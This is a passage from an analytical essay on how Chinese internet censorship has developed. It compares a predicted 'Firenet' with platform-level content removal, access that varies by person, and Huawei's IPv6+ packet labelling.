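Something like Hu's Firenet exists, but it works on Chinese platforms. Between 2021 and 2025 the authorities removed 828 million items, about 450,000 a day, and acted against 170 million accounts, according to an official's article translated by Cowhig (2026). The platforms do much of this work, and Batke and Edelson expect language models to make it cheaper, because software can now judge a phrase by its context instead of matching keywords. Hu was right that technology would make filtering more precise.

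Hu wrongly expected selective removal of content to replace the Firewall, when it depends on the Firewall. A company can delete a single post because it runs the service and can read everything on it. The Firewall can't filter out individual posts on an encrypted foreign site unless the site's owner cooperates. Google and Facebook both tried to design censored services for China, but neither got into the market. By blocking foreign platforms, the state moves people onto domestic ones, where selective removal works.

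China has also made internet access vary by person, which Hu did not mention. Batke and Edelson give the example of a trusted researcher at a state-backed laboratory who may get reliable access to the programming site GitHub, while people in Xinjiang may lose services that work elsewhere. A member of Shanghai's municipal congress proposed opening the internet in universities, financial districts and free-trade zones, but the newspaper site that carried the proposal quietly removed it.

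The closest technical match to a Firenet is IPv6+, a modified set of network rules from the Chinese company Huawei. It adds some information about a message's content to the outside of each data packet, so a filter could discard particular messages without opening them. Chinese hospitals, schools and financial institutions already use networks built on it. But IPv6+ can label only traffic that starts on such a network, so it would give the state finer control over domestic messages only. The state would still have to block or allow an encrypted foreign newspaper's entire site.
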